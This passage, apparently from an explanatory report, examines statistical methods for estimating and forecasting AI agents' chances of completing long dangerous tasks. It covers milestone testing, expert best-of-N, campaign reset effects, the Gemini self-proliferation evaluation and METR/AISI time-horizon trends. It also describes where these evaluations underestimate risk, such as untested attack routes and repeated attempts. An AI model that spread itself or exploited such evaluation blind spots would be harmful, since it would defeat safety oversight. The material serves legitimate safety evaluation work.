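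An evaluator who studies one attack needs the failure rate within that attack. Say an agent gets through the first half of the attack, measured in human time, in 50% of runs. Its chance of finishing the whole attack is 25% if the failure rate is constant, 35% if k is 0.6 and 6% if k is 2. Using k = 0.6 from a curve fitted across many tasks would overstate the risk if the failure rate within this attack is constant or rising.

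### Steps of unequal difficulty

If an evaluator has tested every step separately and the success rates differ, putting their average into p^n always overstates their product, because the average understates the effect of the hard steps. For example, if a task has 31 steps with a success rate of 0.99 and one with a rate of 0.05, the average is 0.96. That gives a completion probability of 28%, but the product of the rates is less than 4%.

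If the evaluator instead pools passes and failures from whole runs, the formula overstates the chance of finishing when the hard step comes late and understates it when the hard step comes early. In the earlier table of 20 runs on a six-step task, the agent passed 62 of the 81 steps it attempted. The formula gives a 20% chance of finishing, but only one run in 20 finished. If nine of ten runs fail at the first step of a ten-step task and the tenth run finishes, the agent has passed 10 of 19 attempted steps. The formula then gives 0.2%, although 10% of the runs finished.

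The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range longer tasks were harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who assumed that the first tenfold increase was typical would overestimate the agent's progress, and therefore the risk.

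Tasks of the same length also differ widely in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from February 2026, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, using a similar definition, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the lower estimates came partly from tasks whose human completion times were only guesses.

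### Recovery from mistakes

Under the formula p^n, a run ends at the first failed step, but an agent may notice a failed command and try something else. If an evaluator counts every such error as a failed step, p^n understates the chance of finishing. With a first-try success rate of 0.95 on each of 32 steps, the formula gives 19%. If the agent also recovers from half of its failures, its effective success rate per step is 0.975 and it finishes 44% of the time.

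This correction applies only to first-try success rates. If an evaluator records whether the agent eventually passed each step, the success rates already include repairs, and adding them again would overstate risk.

Forecasters who assume that models will keep recovering from mistakes at the same rate will probably understate what later models can finish. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

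### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an evaluator tests two steps separately and the agent passes each one half the time. If the results are independent, the agent passes both steps in 25% of runs. If the same runs pass both, perhaps because they started with the right plan, the figure is 50%. If whatever helps with one step prevents the other, it could be zero. The agent is more likely to pass or fail both steps together when they draw on the same skill or information. When this happens, p^n understates the completion probability.

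The effect grows with the number of steps. If half of an agent's runs start from a good plan and pass each step with probability 0.99, while the rest pass each step with probability 0.90, then 38% of runs finish a 32-step task. Applying the average success rate of 0.945 to every run would give only 16%. A sign that runs differ in this way is that they tend either to finish or to stop early. *The Horizon Gap* similarly says that real runs tend to go well or derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen.

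If the evaluator measures each step's success rate among the runs of the whole task that reached that step, multiplying the rates gives exactly the share of runs that finished, whether or not the steps are independent. The independence assumption matters when the rates come from separate tests of each step, or when the evaluator uses early steps to estimate success on later ones that no run has reached.

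Repeated runs of the same whole task also agree more often than they would if each run were independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a fitted curve with independent runs. We therefore can't infer much about a single dangerous task from a 50% success rate across many tasks, because the agent may succeed on that one every time or never.

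## Testing the agent from prepared midpoints

If every run stops at a bottleneck step, the evaluator learns nothing about how hard the later steps are. To find out, the evaluator can start the agent after the bottleneck, in an environment where someone has already completed the earlier steps.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and other researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this approach, the milestone method, in 2024. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the agent many times as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and records how often it passes this one. The product of the pass rates is the estimated completion probability:

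P(finish) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(n | n − 1)

Here P(2 | 1) is the chance of passing milestone 2 when milestone 1 is already done. Unlike p^n, the formula allows each milestone its own pass rate. The prepared state can come from a human-written solution, as the DeepMind team's did, or from an earlier run in which the agent passed the previous milestone.

Testing from midpoints helps most when full successes are rare. Suppose a task has four milestones and an agent passes each one 10% of the time, so it finishes one run in 10,000. If a failure ends the run, 360 runs from the start contain about 400 attempts at milestones, of which 360 are at the first milestone, about 36 at the second and 4 at the third. The agent will probably never reach the fourth. There is a 96% chance that no run finishes, which would lead the evaluator to estimate a success rate of zero.

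If the agent instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, for the same total of 400, it should pass each about ten times. The product of the four pass rates then has a standard error of about 64% of the true value, compared with more than five times the true value for the 360 full runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that N attempts at each milestone never give a larger variance than N full runs, provided the task consists of these milestones in this order.

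### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes finish, so they could compare the estimates with actual results. The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved running code, searching through files and solving puzzles. Several came from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The agents used GPT-4o or, mostly on easier tasks, GPT-3.5. They had to submit an answer at each milestone. The researchers did 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

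The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other rule only the final answer counted. These are the results for six of the tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper limit | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
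| Follow clues through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate refrigerant quantities | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a sales spreadsheet | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The method worked well under strict grading, with only one of the ten success rates falling outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, all above the upper limit. Two of these exceeded the limit only slightly (76% against 75%, and 25% against 23%), which could easily be chance, because a success rate from 100 runs is uncertain by several percentage points. The other five gaps are too large to explain that way, and the milestone estimate was below the final-answer success rate on all ten tasks.

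The method underestimates how often agents succeed because it counts only one way of solving the task. Agents that analysed the sales spreadsheet got the right final answer in 95% of runs, but in 22% of runs they did so without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger underestimate on tasks such as debugging a large program, where a programmer could sensibly start with any of several faults.

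Running more attempts does not correct a milestone estimate that leaves out a route. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing an attack by the route that the evaluator has divided into milestones, and a 5% chance by a route that the evaluator did not think of. The true completion probability is 6%, but as the evaluator adds attempts, the milestone estimate will settle at 1% and its interval will narrow around that wrong number.

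GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are far behind current models, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to evaluations today. But the estimate is biased for any model, because it leaves out successes by other routes. *Prefix Executability* (2026) notes the same problem in scores based on a reference solution. The bias may be worse with stronger models if they find more routes that the evaluator missed.

Using fewer milestones and defining them as states instead of methods reduces the bias here too. Comparing the estimate with full runs graded only on their outcome can reveal the remaining bias only if it is large, because nearly all full runs will fail on tasks hard enough to need the milestone method.

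### Expert best-of-N

Sometimes an agent cannot pass a milestone even when started just before it. For these cases, the DeepMind team proposed a method called expert best-of-N, which measures how much help the agent needs. Before each action, the evaluator samples N possible actions from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

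The method converts the help into a probability. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These weights add up to 1 over all positions, so they can serve as rough guesses of the probability that the agent would take each action unaided.

The weight is never more than 1/2, even when every action on the list would have worked. An expert who accepts the model's first suggestion ten times in a row ends up with an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although the agent apparently needed no help. The statistically correct weight is the probability that the agent takes the action unaided, divided by the probability that the action is chosen with the expert's help. On an easy step, that ratio is close to 1.

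Højmark and colleagues tried expert best-of-N on the same ten tasks, with three assisted runs per task and 16 candidate actions at each step. The agent solved the doubling task unaided in 96% of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, about what eight first choices in a row would produce (1 in 256). For the refrigerant task it estimated 0.2%, against a true rate of 91%. The estimates had little relation to the true success rates, and on nine of the ten tasks they were lower than those of the milestone method, even though the researchers left failed assisted runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

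Rescaling the results would not fix this. If someone adds a trivial action, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task, the estimate halves but the agent's chance of finishing hardly changes. After enough additions, the easy task has the same estimate as a very hard one, so no formula can convert that estimate into the true probability for both tasks.

The method can reveal rare actions that an evaluator would probably miss in a few unaided runs. If an expert can guide an agent through an attack by choosing only among the agent's own suggestions, the agent can produce every action the attack requires. But this does not show how likely the agent is to finish the attack alone, and the expert may have to read many suggestions at every step.

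### From one run to a campaign

Both methods estimate the chance that a single run succeeds. In an October 2026 preprint, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much a campaign's risk depends on whether a failure erases all progress (full reset) or none. They count attempts at single milestones instead of whole runs.

An agent might have 50 attempts at a task with four milestones, and a 1% chance of passing each milestone per attempt. With full reset, it needs four passes in a row. Such a streak can start at any of the first 47 attempts, each time with a probability of 0.01^4, or 1 in 100 million, so the chance of finishing is at most 47 in 100 million. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four passes anywhere among the 50 attempts, and the binomial distribution gives a 0.16% chance of finishing.

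| What a failure erases | Chance of finishing within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| All progress | Less than 1 in 2 million |
| Progress since the start or since a save point after milestone 2 | At most 1 in 89,000 |
| Nothing except the attempt | About 1 in 630 (0.16%) |

An agent that keeps all its progress is more than 3,000 times as likely to finish as one that resets fully, even though both have the same skill at each milestone. Doubling the campaign to 100 attempts roughly doubles the chance of finishing with full reset, but raises the chance with retained progress more than elevenfold, from 0.16% to 1.8%.

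For k milestones and B attempts, the paper approximates the probability of success as Bp^k with full reset and (Bp)^k/k! with retained progress. These approximations hold when the number of attempts is large and success is still unlikely. With only 50 attempts, the second formula gives 0.26%, compared with the exact value of 0.16%.

Many real tasks probably fall between the two extremes. A password that an agent has found may still work after its next step fails, unless the failure sets off an alarm. Developers also design agents to keep their progress. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) describes web agents that store useful opening sequences from earlier attempts and choose one to start the next attempt from. Adding this feature to the scaffold can greatly increase the risk from a campaign even if the model's pass rate at every milestone stays the same. Evaluators who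 report a campaign risk should therefore say which kind of reset they assumed.

### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this analysis to a result from the DeepMind team's 2024 evaluation. The evaluation tested self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself, partly with a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone, or forty attempts per model. Using the upper end of a 97.5% Bayesian interval, the DeepMind team concluded that the chance of finishing in one run was below 1 in 2,700, but they made no claim about repeated attempts.

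The reanalysis calculates how long a campaign could be with the forty failures still showing, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing is at most 1%. The first step is to find which pass rates are plausible, meaning that they would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. Among these, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the pass rate is 8.8% at each. That chance is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

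With full reset, a simple bound keeps the total risk under 1% for up to 169 attempts, which contain 166 possible starting places for such a streak. The bound slightly overstates the risk because it ignores the attempts the agent uses up in failed streaks. A computer-assisted proof that counts them raises the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures are enough to keep the risk bound under 1% for only 10 attempts.

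Further testing helps far more in one case than in the other. The paper repeats the calculation for different numbers of failures, with the same confidence level and risk limit:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset (simple bound) | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures at each milestone roughly halves the highest plausible pass rate. With full reset, the chance of four passes in a row then falls by a factor of about 14, so an evaluator can rule out the same risk over about 14 times as many attempts. With retained progress, the number of attempts only about doubles. Ruling out a 1% risk over 1,000 attempts would then require more than 1,000 failures at each milestone, which is impractical when one attempt takes hours.

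The reset rule also affects where to test. Suppose a task has three milestones that the agent must pass without a failure, then a save point, then one last milestone that it can retry without repeating the first three. In a long enough campaign, an agent that gets past the first three will almost certainly pass the last one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, when the overall risk is small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the first three. An evaluator who assumes that any failure sends the agent back to the start would divide the tests equally among all four.

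### When prepared states mislead

These limits rest on the assumption that, at every point in the campaign, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. The tests do not check this assumption. If the prepared states are harder for the agent than the states it reaches by itself, the real risk can exceed the stated limit.

Prepared states can be harder to continue from than states the agent reached itself, because they leave something out. *RippleCP* (2026), which studies saved states of programming agents, restores the files and the history the agent can see, but not running programs or open sessions with tools. An agent that had started a server or logged in to another machine would have to notice the loss and repeat the work. Human-written states may also lack notes the agent would have made for itself, or have files organised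 in a way it would not have chosen.

When the prepared state comes from an expert's clean solution, the agent may also pass later milestones more often than it would in a real run, because it starts without any mistakes of its own. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that earlier errors in a model's history make further errors more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. The paper also reports a review of failed agent runs, in which something similar was judged to have happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks, though deciding which steps were wrong was subjective.

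The effect may be weaker in current models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, larger models still showed self-conditioning, but letting a model reason before it answered removed the effect. Those experiments used simple lookup and addition tasks, so the result may not carry over to a long attack in which an early mistake also changes the environment.

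*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how often programming agents succeed when they restart from different points in recorded runs. In one run, the expected success rate was 62% from step 7 but 12% from step 32, even though the agent had done more work by then. A prepared state based on step 32 would therefore make the agent look much weaker than one based on step 7, and one based on a human-written solution might produce a different result again.

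Testing from midpoints can also overstate an agent's ability if the evaluator provides a fresh budget at every milestone, because the agent may then have several times as much in total as it would in a real run. Højmark and colleagues limited each full run to 30 messages, and an agent that started at a later milestone received only the messages left over from the earlier run.

Evaluators can check the assumption for early milestones. If 40 of 100 full runs reach milestone 2, they can compare the pass rate in those 40 runs with the rate from the prepared state. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the estimates for later milestones too. Evaluators most need prepared states for the milestones past the bottleneck, but they can't make this comparison there because no full runs reach those milestones.

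The formula can also underestimate the risk when attempts share a cause. A task might have two milestones and depend entirely on how the user words the request. The model cooperates and passes every milestone with one wording in ten, and always refuses with the rest. An evaluator who draws a new wording for every test measures a 10% pass rate at each milestone. For a campaign of two attempts with retained progress, the formula gives 10% × 10%, or 1%. But a user who keeps the same wording throughout has a 10% chance of finishing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that an average pass rate is not enough. The limit on the pass rate has to hold whatever has already happened in the campaign. This condition also rules out an agent that learns from its failures and exceeds the measured rate.

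### Forecasting rare successes from many samples

Other researchers have tried to predict rare behaviour without dividing the task into milestones. A model that refuses a prompt nearly every time may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured this chance for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts of the same kind.

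In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues point out that underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. They assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses risk estimates for single prompts to predict the worst case among untested prompts.

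These methods are hard to apply to agents. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model, without sampling thousands of answers. The probability that an agent completes a task can't be calculated this way, so an evaluator would have to estimate it by running the agent repeatedly on every version of the instructions.

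Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predict how many problems in a set a model will solve at least once if it has many attempts at each. The average success rate is not enough to predict this. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt will solve about 63% of them within 100 attempts. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest has the same average, but it will still have solved only 1% after 100 attempts.

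Their method therefore estimates how success rates vary across the problems by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the number of successes on each. It also allocates more attempts to the hardest problems, because those determine how much a large number of attempts will help. The researchers checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and getting models to comply with harmful requests, and their method came closest to the true values. One older method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart, sometimes predicted that the model would solve more than 100% of the problems. Another consistently predicted too few successes when the number of attempts was large.

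This approach assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model reflects on its failures or repairs its earlier code, although agents commonly use such methods. Their forecast is also an average over a set of problems. If an agent has failed all ten runs of one attack, the prediction for that attack comes mostly from how the agent did on other tasks, which may not resemble it.

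The statistical methods most similar to the milestone method also multiply the probabilities of intermediate stages, but in these methods the stages are chosen from the data. Engineers use one of them, subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare structural failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, using increasingly severe responses as the stages. Any response above a given severity counts, however the model arrived at it, so the estimate doesn't depend on one route as it does in the milestone method. But subset simulation requires a score for how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, so for a long attack the evaluator still has to score partial completion.

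*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a related technique inside small models with one to four layers to estimate the chance of outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The paper's new method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method with that tendency may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. The milestone method and expert best-of-N both tend to underestimate, so evaluators should be wary of using a low estimate from either as evidence that a model is safe to release.

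## Fitting a trend and reading off a date

A completion probability describes one model on the day of the test. To forecast when models will finish a task, an evaluator plots the results of several models, fits a line or curve through them, and extends it until it reaches a target. The forecast date can vary by years across reasonable choices of which result to plot, what to plot it against, which models to include and what kind of curve to fit.

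### One data set, four forecasts

Suppose that the best available models complete an average of 4, 8 and 16 steps of a 32-step attack at months 0, 8 and 16. (The numbers are invented.)

A straight line through the last two points rises by one step a month and reaches 32 steps at month 32. But the average has also doubled every eight months, and one more doubling would bring it to 32 at month 24.

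A forecaster who expects progress to slow near the end might fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that in this case levels off at 32 steps. The usual method is to convert each average into log-odds, the natural logarithm of steps completed divided by steps not completed, and fit a straight line to the results. The three averages have log-odds of −1.95, −1.10 and 0, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.12 a month. The curve never reaches 32 steps, but it reaches 31, a log-odds of 3.43, at about month 45.

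The constant step-success model instead gives an estimate for the present. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of 0.9533 per step. If the model is right, 0.9533^32, or about 22%, of runs already complete all 32 steps at month 16.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the last two points | Average reaches 32 at month 32 |
| Continued doubling | Average reaches 32 at month 24 |
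| Logistic curve | Average reaches 31 at about month 45, and never 32 |
| Constant step success | 22% of runs already finish at month 16 |

The first three methods forecast the average, which reaches 32 only when every run finishes. The first full completion normally comes earlier, but it is hard to tell from the average how much earlier, because very different sets of runs can have the same average. The average could reach 31 without any full completion, if every run failed at the last step.

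Under the constant step-success model, the completion probability is 0.1% at month 0, 2.5% at month 8 and 22% at month 16. An evaluator who makes ten runs at month 16, eight months before the earliest date in the table, has a more than 90% chance of seeing at least one full completion. An evaluator who makes 100 runs at month 8 has about the same chance.

The date of the first full completion depends on how many runs someone pays for, so a forecast should give the date when the completion probability reaches a chosen level. If the log-odds of the step success rate continue along a straight line, that probability reaches 50% at about month 24 and 90% at about month 43. At month 24, runs would still complete only 23 steps on average.

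### What to plot

The average number of steps completed starts to rise before any run finishes, but its trend depends on how the test's author divided the task. In the earlier example of a 32-step task that takes an expert 20 hours, the first 4, 8 and 16 steps take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 hours. If the hours completed keep doubling every eight months, they reach 20 at about month 32, not at month 24 as the trend in steps implies.

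Plotting completion probability avoids this problem, but the early data contain almost no information. With ten runs per model and the probabilities above, the month-8 model has a 77% chance of never finishing. The evaluator would probably record no full completions for the first two models and about two in ten for the third, and many curves fit those results.

If the evaluator has measured each step separately, the log-odds of its success rate are a better choice. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line through them never predicts a success rate above 100%. The evaluator can also use them to see when one step will delay the whole task. Suppose a bottleneck step's success rate rises from 1% to 2% to 4% over the same 16 months. The line through its log-odds reaches 50% at about month 52, so on this trend the completion probability can't reach 50% before then. The drawback is that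 distinguishing 1% from 2% takes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

Time horizons draw on many tasks and have no fixed ceiling, so they are easier to follow over several years. But the date when models reach a 20-hour horizon is only a rough guide to when they will complete a particular 20-hour attack.

### What to plot it against

Most forecasters plot results against release dates so they can read a date off the line. They assume that everything behind past progress, including more computing power, better training methods and more spending, will together keep producing the same rate of improvement.

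Forecasting from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, separates out one of those causes. The forecaster must then also forecast how fast compute will grow, and misses gains from better training methods. Kwa and colleagues mention that Pimpale and others have used compute and other measures to forecast benchmark scores.

An evaluator can also use a general capability score, which combines results from many tests. The evaluator estimates the score a model needs to finish the task, then forecasts when models will reach it. This uses far more data than one task provides, but the rate of progress is still uncertain. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by 16.4 points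 a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. If a task required a score 28 points above today's best, models would reach it in about 20 months at the first rate and 24 months at the second.

### Which models to include

Forecasters usually include only models that were the best available at some point, because cheaper and smaller models flatten the trend. In the invented data, the best-fitting straight line through all three averages reaches 32 steps at month 38. If the evaluator adds a small model from month 14 that averages 6 steps, the line reaches 32 steps only at month 54, even though the best models have not changed.

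Developers also have models that the public doesn't. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put its recent progress at 1.7 times the previous rate, and that METR's later estimate, in November 2026, was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

Even a single model's release date can be ambiguous. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one became the first model to complete an attack called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster who records only the first version's result would miss this improvement, while using the original release date for the later result would make the improvement appear to have happened earlier than it did.

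### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's estimates show how quickly a published trend can change. They come from self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses each model's success rates to calculate an 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models.

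In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. So three months of new results and analysis would have moved the forecast date more than a year earlier.

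To test whether the trend depended on one unusual model, AISI refitted it without each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the 8-hour horizon 20 to 25 months away. But this check can't detect a problem with the tasks, since every model attempted the same ones. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six.

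Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend had implied. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. AISI had no harder tasks available, so it could not tell how far the two models' horizons extended, or whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. The fixed token limit may also make the trend look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

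Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also found faster recent growth with a different set of cyber tests. The Decoder reports that the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, excluding Mythos Preview. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend comes from a peculiarity of its tasks, although all three groups rely on similar ways of timing people and test many of the same models.

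### METR's trend and its starting date

METR's trend covers a longer period, from 2019 to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% time horizon for models released in that period and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of tasks and compared doubling times from the old and new tasks for three starting dates.

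The last column below is a simple projection from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It starts from the model's 320-minute horizon in the new estimates and applies the new doubling time until the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
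| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing only the starting date moves the forecast by 17 months. METR did not retest the pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so the new figure in the top row combines old and new estimates.

New tasks can change the rate too. METR's update lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the line between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, so the trend among recent models depends heavily on guesses about how long the others take.

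A short series is also much more sensitive to errors in the latest result. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but one correction for errors in the human timings would cut this to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the trend from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the correction lengthens the doubling time from about 4.5 months to 5. If the trend starts at GPT-5 (August 2025) instead, it lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 months to 5.4. This makes it hard to tell whether progress has recently sped up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

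### How much modelling assumptions matter

METR's March 2026 study of modelling assumptions calculated how much several reasonable changes would affect the estimates:

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow | Falls by up to 20% for recent models |
| Fit a different type of success curve | Falls by up to 35% for recent models |
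| Use only tasks METR has kept private | Falls by 40% for Opus 4.6, usually changes by 5–10% for others |
| Count every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in human completion times | Might fall by 25–40% for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |
| Draw a different sample of similar tasks | Often changes by a factor of 2 in either direction |

METR had already made the first correction when it published the study. The private tasks matter because a model might have seen the public ones in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributed most of Opus 4.6's drop to the model's strong results on five public machine-learning tasks.

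The study also compared how well different curves predicted results on groups of related tasks that METR had left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

These errors can be large in percentage terms but still shift a forecast date by only months. Restricting the data to private tasks and correcting for timing errors cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 1.2 doublings. The forecast date for any later milestone then moves later by about three months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or eight months if it doubles every 196 days. An error in the doubling time itself matters more because its effect accumulates with every doubling.

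*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, found the same pattern. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are relative to easy ones, which might change the trend.

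### The case for extending the trend

METR's main argument is that the growth rate is more reliable than any single measurement. If the test's tasks are too easy, every model's measured horizon is too high, but the growth rate from one model to the next hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues calculate that their long-term forecast would still hold if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. At seven months per doubling, such an error would shift the forecast date by just under two years.

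They also measured the rate since 2023 without the very short tasks needed to test early models, and it was consistent with the rate since 2019. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing environments or limited resources, but improved at a similar rate on them.

A January 2026 note on the metric's limitations by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons vary widely between fields, with those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon around 2030. He also warned that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration, so it isn't clear what a horizon of months or years would mean.

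METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejects a logistic curve because growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This objection doesn't apply to the logistic curve in the 32-step example, where the number of steps sets the ceiling.

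AISI is more cautious about its own curve. It says that the curve is not a prediction, and that the evidence does not show how the pace of progress will change or when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. I think AISI is right to be cautious about a specific date, but a government still has to decide how soon to prepare. An official who refuses to extrapolate and leaves current defences unchanged is acting as if progress will be slow.

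### The case against relying on it

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the sampling problem affects the length of the horizon more than the doubling time. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because performance on realistic tasks might improve at a different rate.

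Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raises a different objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He thinks extrapolation is misleading for tasks that AI systems can't do at all, because forecasters tend to imagine a slightly better version of today's systems. He accepts that it often works well for tasks the systems can already do with some minimal competence. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which left out question answering, programming and mathematics. All three had become central by 2025.

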